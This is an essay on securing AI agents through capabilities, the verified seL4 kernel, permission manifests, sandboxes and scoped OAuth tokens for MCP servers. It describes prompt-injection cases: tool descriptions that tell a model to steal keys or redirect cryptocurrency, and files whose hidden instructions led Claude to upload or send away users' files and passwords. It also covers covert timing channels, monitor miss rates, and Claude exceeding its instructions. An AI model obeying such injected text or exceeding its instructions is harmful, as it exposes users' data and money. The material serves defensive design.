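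In both of those runs, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had to endorse the file to do what the user asked, so it did, and it paid the attacker. Without the power to endorse, it would have blocked the attack, but it also could not have paid a genuine bill from such a file. Garby and colleagues note that other systems of this kind have failed in a similar way, and they regard this as a limit of the whole approach. A label showing that a payment instruction came from the file the user named does not establish that the bill is genuine.

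## Proved limits on access: the seL4 kernel

Capabilities and labels are only useful if access rights stay where the designers put them. Saltzer and Schroeder raised this issue when they asked whether O'Hara could ever access file X. For some systems, no general method can answer that question, while for others a short calculation is enough. The engineers of the seL4 operating-system kernel have proved an answer for the code itself.

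### Why no general method exists

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned O'Hara's question into mathematics. Their model consists of an access matrix and a finite list of commands that change it. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. A command that lets owners share files, for example, would be:

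> If *own* is in (owner, file), enter *read* into (friend, file).

A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it. By this definition, any owner who can share a file makes the matrix unsafe. The auditor therefore removes the trusted parties from the matrix before checking what the others could do.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the commands to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the matrix. A right that the row holds over itself records the symbol in the square, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Ownership rights link each square to the next. At each step, a command checks the current state and symbol, replaces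 them with new ones, and adds a row if the machine needs more tape. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach that state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary matrix is safe.

Some restrictions make the question answerable. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can answer it, but may be far too slow to use. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems whose commands each perform a single operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found that a proof about these systems wrongly assumed that rights could only accumulate, and corrected it in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

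The main result still allows a proof that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would just have to work on individual or restricted cases.

### Take-grant rules

According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a restricted case in the same year. An algorithm can decide safety for their system in time proportional to its size. This line of work produced the take-grant model, which Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, describe as the classical model for capability systems. It represents programs and resources as points in a graph, with an arrow from each holder of a right to the thing the right covers. Four rules change the graph:

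- **Take:** a program with the take right over X can copy any right that X holds.
- **Grant:** a program with the grant right over X can give X a copy of any right it holds itself.
- **Create:** a program can add a new point and receive rights over it.
- **Remove:** a program can give up rights it holds.

Commands in the 1976 model can test for any combination of rights, which makes them flexible enough to carry out general computation. Under the fixed take-grant rules, rights can move only along existing take and grant arrows, and a new point starts out connected only to its creator. An auditor can therefore look for chains of arrows in the starting graph without considering every possible order of events.

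### Confinement among four components

A similar argument works for object-capability systems. In this drawing, each arrow is a reference:

```
Mail reader ---------> Summariser

Payment service -----> Bank connection
```

Suppose an attacker controls the mail reader and wants to use the bank connection. Only a component with references to both could give one a reference to the other, and no component has both. The same is true of every other pair across the gap, so no component can send the first reference from one side to the other. Creating new objects does not help, because they start with only the references their creators give them. The gap will remain after any number of messages, whatever code the four components contain.

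The confinement test that Miller and colleagues describe works only if the graph includes every component and reference. If the program that started these four components kept a reference to each, it could give the mail reader a reference to the bank connection. The auditor would therefore have to trust that program or make sure it gave up its references.

KeyKOS, the system Hardy worked on, used this principle in its factories, which created fresh copies of a protected program. A customer might want to run confidential data through a program whose author wanted to keep the code secret. The factory held the code and the capabilities that each copy would start with. Before using a copy, the customer could check whether any of those capabilities would let it send data out, and so did not have to read the code or trust its author.

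### How seL4 represents capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system reduced to a few services such as running programs, managing memory and passing messages. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. This makes the kernel small enough to verify, with about 10,000 lines of proved code.

The kernel keeps capabilities in protected tables, and programs refer to them by number. In an example from Elkaduwe and colleagues, a program asks to send a message using capability number FA10. The kernel follows entry FA in the program's first table to a second table, where entry 10 is a capability for a message channel. It then checks that this capability includes the right to send. A hijacked program can try every possible number, but it will find only the capabilities already in its own tables. At Tymshare, by contrast, the name (SYSX)BILL meant the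 same file to every program.

Capabilities also control memory. A program needs a capability for unused memory to create anything, so it cannot consume more than its supervisor has allotted. The kernel records which capabilities came from which others, so the supervisor can withdraw all of a subsystem's rights in one operation.

Message channels can carry data alone, or also capabilities if the sender holds the grant right. seL4 has no take right. Elkaduwe and colleagues used a model of these rules to work out where capabilities can go. They put two components in the same group if a chain of grant links joins them, whichever way the links point. Direction does not matter because once a program grants its neighbour a capability to the program itself, the neighbour can grant capabilities back.

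The result is that if *x* and *y* start in different groups, no sequence of system calls will let *x* pass a capability to *y*. This test of group membership may flag leaks that could never occur, but it does not miss any in the model. In the drawing above, a designer could let the summariser send text to the payment service over a channel without the grant right, and the two pairs would remain separate groups. The summariser could then influence the payment service, but neither it nor the mail reader could acquire the bank connection.

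### What the proofs establish

An access model can be safe even if the program based on it is full of errors. To rule out such errors, seL4's developers completed a proof of functional correctness in 2009, which shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. They used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The proof excludes whole classes of error, including the buffer overflows through which attackers often take over a kernel. On some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Anything the developers prove about access in the specification then applies to the running kernel.

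Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two such properties. A large system may contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so they grouped its objects under labels, one for each component, and wrote a policy stating which rights each label may have over the others. Let *R*(*s*) be the rights that components actually have in state *s*, expressed in labels, and let *P* be the policy. Suppose component *c* makes a call to the kernel that changes the state from *s* to *s*′. If *R*(*s*) ⊆ *P*, then:

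- **Authority confinement:** *R*(*s*′) ⊆ *P*, so the call creates no right outside the policy.
- **Integrity:** every difference between *s* and *s*′ is a change that *P* allows *c* to make.

Both properties hold from one call to the next, so they cover runs of any length. They require a sensible policy. For instance, *c* must not have full control over a component with a different label, and components that can grant each other capabilities must share a label.

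Sewell and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks and must keep the networks apart. Its router is a full copy of Linux, whose millions of lines of code nobody could realistically verify. A small manager program starts a fresh router for each connection and gives it access to only one network. The theorems limit what the router can change, whatever its code does. They do not apply to the manager, which has enough authority to break the policy, so someone must verify its code separately.

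The work took about ten person-months and revealed no violations in the kernel. An earlier proof had already revealed a few violations in the specification, involving rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a running thread.

Integrity limits what a program can change, and confidentiality limits what it can learn. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced in August that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, with support from Britain's NCSC. That proof completed the main set of security proofs for the kernel on those processors.

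According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code. The developers have an interest in this comparison, but it suggests that the proofs helped prevent defects.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where a fault could still occur. The proofs do not cover about 340 lines of assembly code in the Arm version, or about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that the hardware follows its specification and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Devices that access memory without going through the processor are a particular problem because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs apply only if every such device has a verified driver.

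The system must also start in the right configuration. If a designer gives two components that should be separate write access to each other, the kernel will allow that access. On some versions, a verified program can set up the capabilities from a written description, but a person still has to get that description right.

Confidentiality has stricter conditions. It holds between domains, groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. Until 2026, developers had to fix this schedule when they built the kernel, so a system could not use one schedule for startup and another for normal use. Proofcraft has since added and verified a way to load new schedules while the system runs.

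Most modern computers have several processor cores, but the developers have not verified the version of seL4 in which one kernel manages all the cores, and people have found defects in that version. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate kernel on each core.

### Covert channels

Lampson described a harder problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program written by someone else and wants to be sure the program will not leak it. Taking away the program's access to files and messages is not enough. If the program's owner charges for its use, the amount on the bill could encode some of the data. The program could also alternate between heavy and light work, and an accomplice running on the same machine could read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last route a covert channel because nobody intended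 it to carry information.

seL4's confidentiality proof covers leaks through data stored in the kernel, but not through timing. One program might fill a processor's cache, for example, and another could detect this because its own memory accesses take longer. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are trying to prove that seL4 can prevent such leaks. In the abstracts for seL4's 2026 summit, Rob Sison describes results on part of the problem and lists the remaining proof as future work.

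This matters more when the secret is small. If the channel carried one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, but a 30-megabyte recording would take more than seven years. The attacker also needs a receiver, which could be a second hijacked service with network access. Running the two services on separate machines would remove the shared processor but require more hardware.

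### A model service in a seL4 compartment

seL4 can run a complete Linux system as a guest, so a developer could put an AI service in a compartment without rewriting it. Suppose an office does this with the mail summariser and puts the payment service in another compartment. The summariser can send the payment service text, but not capabilities. An attacker then hijacks the summariser through prompt injection and has it run hostile code.

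| What the hijacked service attempts | Do the proofs rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the payment service's memory | Yes |
| Acquire the capability for the bank connection | Yes, if the policy excludes it |
| Take over its own Linux system | No, but it still has only the compartment's rights |
| Send the payment service a false invoice | No, because the policy permits messages |
| Signal to another compartment through timing | No |
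| Overwrite the kernel through a device with direct memory access | No, unless someone has verified the driver |

The first two answers hold however capable the model is, as long as the assumptions hold. This strongly supports Drexler's boundary argument. Within one machine, the proofs show that the kernel, which runs outside the model, checks access and that rights cannot spread beyond the policy. They do not show that a tool behaves as declared or that the policy gives the service only the rights its task needs.

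Another limit is that seL4 controls access only on its own machine. A password for an outside website is ordinary data to seL4. The kernel can keep it inside a compartment, but cannot control what the password unlocks on someone else's server. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the policy also has to allow a network connection through which every prompt leaves the machine. Running the model locally would avoid this, but would normally require a graphics processor, which accesses memory directly and so brings back the problem of unverified drivers.

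Checking the messages between compartments can reduce the remaining danger. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a checker that runs on seL4 and is proved to accept a request if and only if a written policy allows it. The proof covers every policy in the checker's language. Such a checker might restrict payments to known suppliers, but like origin labels, it could not detect a false invoice.

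### Capsicum, WebAssembly and Linux sandboxes

Developers can get some of the same benefits without switching kernels. Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like system. A program opens the files it needs and then enters a mode in which it can no longer open anything by its global name. It can use only the files it already holds or receives from other programs, and it can reduce its rights to them, for example to read-only. The program's author has to reorganise the code around this switch, and security still depends on the whole FreeBSD kernel, which has no proof like seL4's.

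WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, first designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly component can use only its own memory and call only the functions that its host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening network connections, the component cannot open any. This approach suits small tools that developers can recompile, but its safety depends on the software that runs the components. Microsoft applied the idea to AI tools in 2025 with Wassette, which runs WebAssembly components as MCP tools and denies them file and network access by default.

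AI agents often need ordinary shell commands and existing programs, and much recent work therefore restricts Linux instead. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a lightweight sandbox for code that agents write or download. Wang and Zheng argue that the usual alternatives, containers and small virtual machines, start too slowly and need too much privilege and upkeep. Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* announces a developer preview of a similar sandbox for the company's AI platform. The sandbox limits the files, system calls and network connections a program can use. As Red Hat says, a model cannot negotiate with these limits, but one that can find flaws in Linux could still attack the kernel that enforces them.

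### The adoption argument

Few computers use stronger isolation, and Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that the main barrier is adoption. They say engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, and that these would be adequate if society could rebuild its software from the beginning. But a multi-trillion-dollar industry is already built on insecure foundations. They expect that even a major breach would lead organisations to spend more on familiar methods that do not work, because those count as best practice.

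Peterson and colleagues think the way forward is a "genetic takeover", a term from biology for a process in which a new system grows inside an old one and eventually replaces it. Personal computers, for example, first supplemented mainframes and later displaced them. Peterson and colleagues name seL4 and Capsicum among the promising attempts, but note that none had been widely adopted. Their co-author Miller has long advocated capabilities and helped write *Capability Myths Demolished*, so this is partly an advocate's account of why the idea has not spread.

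The 2026 summit abstracts offer some support for it. One panel describes a deadlock in which nobody invests in verification without a market, no market develops until regulators require verification, and regulators wait for the technology to mature. There are also signs that a takeover has begun. DornerWorks, an engineering company, is building a way to run existing satellite software in a virtual machine on seL4 and move its programs out one at a time, so that the system keeps working throughout. June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, reports that the drafters of a European security standard for operating systems have accepted formal verification as a way to meet its requirements, though the standard is not yet final.

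Technical gaps are a barrier to adoption, as well as the industry's habits. The techniques of the 1970s did not include a proof of a working kernel's code, and the proofs for timing and multiple cores remain unfinished. Another summit abstract calls seL4's use on large servers, where many AI services run, "underexplored".

The work of building on seL4 is a further obstacle, because a microkernel leaves out most of what people expect from an operating system and developers have to supply it. Running Linux as a guest takes little work, but it protects compartments only from each other, so an attacker who takes over one gets everything inside it. Dividing a service into many small compartments gives better protection but requires much more rebuilding. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites seL4 as evidence that developers can verify small, critical components, but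 finds that this takes substantial effort and recommends verifying selected parts rather than whole applications.

AI is now reducing the work that verification takes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines language models with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. This requires little trust in the AI, because a proof checker applies the same standard whether a person or a model wrote the proof. However, the theorems in the seL4 benchmark came from people who had already decided what the kernel should guarantee. For an AI service, someone still has to decide which compartments may communicate and what they may send, because the checker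 would also accept a valid proof about the wrong policy.

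## Permission manifests: from Android apps to AI tool servers

Someone has to write the policy that a kernel or sandbox enforces, and a program's developer usually knows best which files, devices and network connections the program needs. A permission manifest is a file in which the developer lists these in advance, so that other people can check the list and software outside the program can enforce it. Most AI tool servers have no manifest, but every Android app has one, and researchers have studied how developers write them and how users respond to them.

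### How a manifest works

Suppose a company publishes a tool server that lets an AI service look up and add meetings in an office calendar. Its manifest might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "Lists and adds meetings in the office calendar",
  "files":   { "/office/calendar": ["read", "write"] },
  "network": [],
  "shell":   false
}
```

The developer lists the permissions the server needs in a manifest and ships it with the server. A reviewer, perhaps in the office's IT department, compares the list with the server's purpose and would object if a calendar tool requested microphone access. The user or an administrator then consents to the list, and software outside the server enforces the list every time the server runs.

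Now suppose an update to the server adds code that tries to open /office/payroll.csv. The host runs the server in a container, a sandbox with its own view of the file system, and has attached only the calendar folder. The payroll file isn't in that view, so the operating system returns an error. The server may pass this error to the model, and the model may try again, but neither can attach another folder. The server could still erase every meeting in the calendar, because it has write access to that folder.

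Enforcement has to begin before the program can do anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to read a project's settings file at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in that file, and it would run on the computer of anyone who opened the project. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed them by having Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user accepts the folder.

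### Over-requesting on Android

Android runs each app under its own low-privilege account, which by default can open only the app's own files. A developer who wants more access has to list permissions in the app's manifest. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) studied Android 2.2, which had 134 permissions, from changing the wallpaper to sending text messages. When an app asks for the contact list, a library inside the app passes the request to a separate system process, which checks the app's permissions. A check in the library would be useless because the app can bypass it and contact the system process directly. Android had no single point that every request passed through, so complete mediation depended on its engineers having put a check in each function that needed one.

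Felt and colleagues wanted to know whether developers requested only the permissions their apps needed. Android's official documentation gave permission requirements for just 78 functions, so they first had to find the actual requirements. They modified Android to log every permission check, ran tests that covered 85% of its programming interface, and found 1,259 functions that required a permission. They then built Stowaway, a tool that finds the functions an app calls, works out the largest set of permissions it could need, and compares that set with the app's manifest.

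The researchers collected 940 apps and checked Stowaway's results by hand for 40 of them. Stowaway flagged 18 of the 40 for unnecessary permissions, and the researchers confirmed 17. It flagged 323 of the other 900 apps, or 35.8%. More than half of the overprivileged apps had only one extra permission, and few had more than four.

Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers tried to follow least privilege but made mistakes. Some confused permissions with similar names or copied bad advice from message boards. Others requested permissions for actions that another app performed for them. For example, 81% of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture. Developers also had an incentive to request too many permissions, since Android would not automatically install an update that needed more permissions than the previous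 version.

Fail-safe defaults do little about extra permissions. An app that has one still works, so the mistake can remain until someone looks for it or an attacker exploits it.

### What Android users noticed

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 users and in-person interviews with another 25. Android then showed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the interviews, the researchers asked people to install a coupon app without mentioning security. Of the 24 people counted, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but did not look, and ten had never noticed it. Three people said they used to read the permissions but had stopped.

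Few users understood the warnings either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. On the permission to read calendar events, 46 of 101 people answered correctly, while about 11% thought it also let an app add events.

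A fifth of those interviewed could describe cancelling an installation because of an app's permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect others by writing reviews, which most participants read before installing an app.

From version 6.0, Android showed a dialog when an app first needed a permission, and users could grant or refuse each permission separately. The timing gave users some context for the decision. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, studied 1,719 users in ten countries and found that people were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected.

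*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017) reports on 157 people surveyed immediately after they decided whether to grant an app a permission. They were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, but the paper notes that they may have granted the other 10% reluctantly.

However, people can be comfortable with a decision they do not understand. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021) draws on interviews with 20 people and surveys of 1,559. It finds that several misunderstandings were still common under the newer system, and criticises the dialogs for giving users very little information. An approval at first use also normally covers later uses, when the app may use the data for a different purpose.

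### AgentBound: manifests for MCP servers

A manifest suits a tool server better than a whole AI service. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that a fixed policy can fit an agent whose task changes with every request, but a calendar server does the same job whatever the agent is working on.

Many MCP servers run on the user's computer with all the rights of the agent that started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving these servers manifests modelled on Android's. It defines a standard list of kinds of access, such as reading files, making outgoing connections, running commands and recording sound. The paper calls these "capabilities", though they are not unforgeable tokens as in capability-based security. A manifest usually lists only the kinds of access, and the user approves the details when the server runs, including the exact folder or web address.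 If the agent tries to add a kind of access that the manifest leaves out, AgentBound stops.

Existing servers lack these manifests, so Bühler and colleagues built a program that writes them from source code. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, drafts a manifest five times from a server's code and documentation, giving a reason for each entry. The larger GPT-5 then merges the drafts and can check them against the code. Ordinary software rejects any entry not on the standard list.

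The researchers ran this program on 296 of the most popular MCP servers. According to the manifests it wrote, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. If one of those servers were hijacked, it could read a private file and send it away unless the user had approved only harmless folders and addresses.

Bühler and colleagues report 80.9% accuracy for the generated manifests, but that figure is based on only 21 decisions by server maintainers. They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. Seventeen maintainers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and were left out of the calculation. The maintainers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

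Two of the researchers each wrote manifests by hand for 24 servers, deciding whether each server needed each of 17 kinds of access. The program's manifests matched 787 of these 816 decisions, or 96.5%. Most servers need only a few kinds of access, so many of the matches concern access that a server obviously does not need, such as the camera. The program matched the whole manifest for 28 of the 48 servers. It omitted 23 entries that the researchers had included and added six that they had not. This balance of errors is safer than the reverse, because the mistakes would break a server more often than they would grant it too much access.

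AgentBound enforces a manifest by running the server unchanged in a container. It gives the container the approved folders and environment variables (which often hold passwords) and blocks all network addresses except the approved ones. The container adds less than half a second to start-up and under a millisecond to each operation. However, AgentBound installs the server's package before it blocks the network, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access.

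Bühler and colleagues tested this on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight of them and missed those on five. The last server combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop only some of them. These four cases show where the line falls:

| Server | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | The code sends requests to an attacker's address instead of Google's | Blocked, because the user never approved that address |
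| Weather | After a few calls, the tool's description changes and tells the model to fetch keys from a configuration file | Blocked, because the file is out of reach |
| Time | The tool's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers | Missed, because the wallet tool is allowed to make transfers |
| Chat | An attacker slips commands into a database query | Missed, because the server needs the database |

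The time server never accesses anything outside its manifest. It only supplies text, which leads the model to misuse a different server. AgentBound limits what each server can access, but it cannot limit how a server's text affects the model.

Bühler and colleagues generated some of the manifests from harmless versions of the servers and wrote the others by hand, so the tests also leave out an important danger. A program that generates a manifest from malicious code could list the malicious access as something the server needs, leaving only the user to object.

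Even an accurate list of approved addresses can allow too much. Anthropic's desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, ran code in a virtual machine that could connect only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The monitor allowed the connection because the domain was on the list. Anthropic now blocks any request to its service without the session's own token, and advises developers to treat approving a domain as granting access to every function behind it.

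Like seL4, a container controls only its own machine. A remote server can change its behaviour after the user approves it, so the user's main protection is to limit the data and access tokens the server receives.

### Labels and enforced limits

A server's developer writes both the MCP read-only hint and the manifest, and either may be false. The hint doesn't prevent the server from deleting a file, but if the manifest lists only read access, the operating system blocks the deletion. An enforced manifest can therefore limit a dishonest developer, as long as someone notices when the manifest requests more access than the server needs.

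Tool descriptions can also mislead by leaving things out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing text to a file. The tool does this, but it also sends its own name and the length of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. This may be acceptable for an open-source project but not for a company's confidential code.

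Adam and colleagues at Brown University want the host to set separate limits for every tool call, even when it knows nothing about the tool. They start with a program that analyses the tool's source code without running it and lists every effect the tool could have. For the file-writing tool, the list shows that the text can influence both what the tool writes to disk and what it sends over the network, which reveals the hidden reporting. But the analysis cannot show which file a call will change, because the model supplies the file's location only when it makes the call. A host that wanted to confine writing to one folder would therefore have to refuse the tool.

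The tool's developer therefore wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox, which receives its rules from the host with every call. The program analyses the code again to confirm that the developer wrapped every operation and that nothing in the tool can alter the rules. Before each call, the host checks the tool's list of effects against its own policy and decides whether to allow the call. The host might permit writing only in the project folder during one call, and allow a change to a start-up file during another because the user asked for it.

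Under this arrangement, the host does not have to trust the developer to use the sandboxes correctly. It still needs evidence that the server is running the code that the program analysed. Adam and colleagues propose getting this evidence through remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which software a machine is running.

They tested a prototype on one server in three situations, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, the user asks an agent to publish a project on GitHub, and in the harmful version the project contains a secret key. A fixed sandbox around the whole server let the agent publish both versions. In another, the user wants the agent to change the shell's start-up file. The fixed sandbox blocked this because such changes are usually dangerous, and code analysis alone blocked it because it could not determine where the tool would write. Only the combined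 method correctly allowed or blocked the action in all six cases.

The researchers tested the method on six cases they chose themselves, so the results can show that it works but not how often it would. They also supplied the correct policy for each case, whereas a real host would have to derive one from the user's request. The test server was written in Rust, whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals in Python and JavaScript, and Bühler and colleagues cite a finding that 93.3% of MCP servers use those two languages.

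### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before each file change, shell command or network connection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse some things.

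Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses a language model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. Even so, a refusal rate this low is poor support for relying on users to catch dangerous requests.

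Many users also stop the prompts by writing broad exemptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed, for example, any Python program to run, which it considers nearly equivalent. Like Android app developers, these users allowed more access than they needed, and everything still worked.

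A sandbox reduces the number of decisions users have to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved domains. The two restrictions depend on each other. With open network access, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it could read, and if it could change files anywhere, it could tamper with the system and escape the network limits. The agent asks the user for permission only when it needs to go beyond these restrictions. Anthropic found that this cut prompts by 84%.

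The automatic check handles the remaining requests, but it requires trusting a model again. In an early test on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the check missed 17%. In these cases, it usually recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of important systems.

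Neither permission prompts nor automatic checks help much when an attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt, and the colleague ran it. Along with routine steps, the prompt told Claude to read the user's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the safeguards that compare Claude's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by keeping the password file out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

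## Scoped credentials: access tokens in the Model Context Protocol

Keeping a password file out of an agent's reach works only if the agent doesn't need the account. To read a report on another company's server, an agent must present a credential the server accepts, and a sandbox on the user's machine cannot limit what the server then allows. Engineers can give the agent a scoped credential, a token that works only for specified operations, resources and recipients, and only for a limited time.

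OAuth is the most widely used standard for issuing these tokens. It lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a revision that is still formally a draft.

### One request and its tokens

Suppose an office manager asks an AI service to summarise the sales report for the first quarter. A storage company holds the report, and the service reaches it through a remote MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the host's MCP client gets access, and a companion page covers the last step:

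1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply leads the client to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens for it. The reply should also list the scopes the call needs. A scope is a short label for a set of rights, such as "files:read".
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the manager's browser. The manager logs in there and approves the request, so the client never handles the password.
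3. The authorization server returns a code through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also sends a secret it made at the start, which proves that the same program is finishing the process.
4. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the MCP server.
5. The MCP server checks the token. It then requests the report from the storage company with a different token, which the storage company's own authorization server issued.

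| Party | What it holds | Where that works |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Password | Authorization server |
| Model | Nothing | Nowhere |
| MCP client | Token A, for reading files | MCP server |
| MCP server | Token B, for the stored files | Storage company |

The model doesn't need a token because the client can add one after the model produces the tool call. If the host keeps tokens out of the model's context and away from any shell the model can use, prompt injection could not make the model email the token to a stranger, though it could still make the model request the wrong file.

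MCP forbids token passthrough, in which the client obtains a token for the storage company and the MCP server forwards it unchanged. Using one token throughout might be simpler for a developer, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several risks. The client could use the token directly with the storage company, bypassing any checks or request limits in the MCP server. The storage company's logs may show the wrong party as the source of a request. If a server doesn't check whom a token was meant for, a thief can use a stolen token to take data out through that server. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

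Audience restriction is meant to stop a server from using a token it receives at another server. When the client requests a token, it names the MCP server that will receive it, and the authorization server ties the token to that name. The MCP server must reject any token meant for another recipient, so a malicious weather server cannot use the token it receives at a calendar server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that this works only where the authorization server supports it. Clients must name the recipient even if the authorization server ignores the name.

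Using separate tokens brings back a version of Hardy's problem, because the storage company receives only token B. If token A permits reading and token B permits reading and writing, only the MCP server's own code prevents a write.

The MCP maintainers also describe an attack on servers that connect clients to an outside service and use the same fixed ID with that service for every client. After the manager approves that ID once, the outside service may leave a cookie in the browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, lists the attacker's own address as the place to send the code, and emails the manager a link. When the manager clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then act as the manager. To prevent this, the MCP server must get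 the manager's consent for each new client before contacting the outside service.

### The July 2026 specification

Authorization is still optional in the current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, and the authorization rules cover only servers that the client reaches over the web. A server running on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from environment variables. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of the about 2,000 MCP servers it examined. The scan predates the current version.

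Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in the July version and finds no fundamentally new concepts. For example, if a login reply identifies the authorization server that sent it, the client must check that this is the server it contacted. Otherwise, a malicious authorization server could trick the client into sending it a code that a legitimate server had issued.

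The specification tells clients to follow least privilege and request only the scopes they need, but it also has them request every scope the MCP server advertises if the server's first reply doesn't list any. The maintainers argue that a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes matter, so the authorization server and the user should decide. The user's part in that decision is weak protection, given how few Android users read a list of permissions.

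Under the other rule, when a call fails because the token lacks a scope, the client requests a new token with the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose rights it needs elsewhere. An agent that reads files, then sends mail, then deletes a folder may still hold all three rights afterwards, because nothing in this procedure removes a right when the job that needed it is over. The maintainers warn that a broad token is hard to revoke, because revoking it stops every job that depends on it.

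Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful. The specification recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum. Clients can obtain a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. Long tasks need this, but it lets an agent's access last much longer than any one access token.

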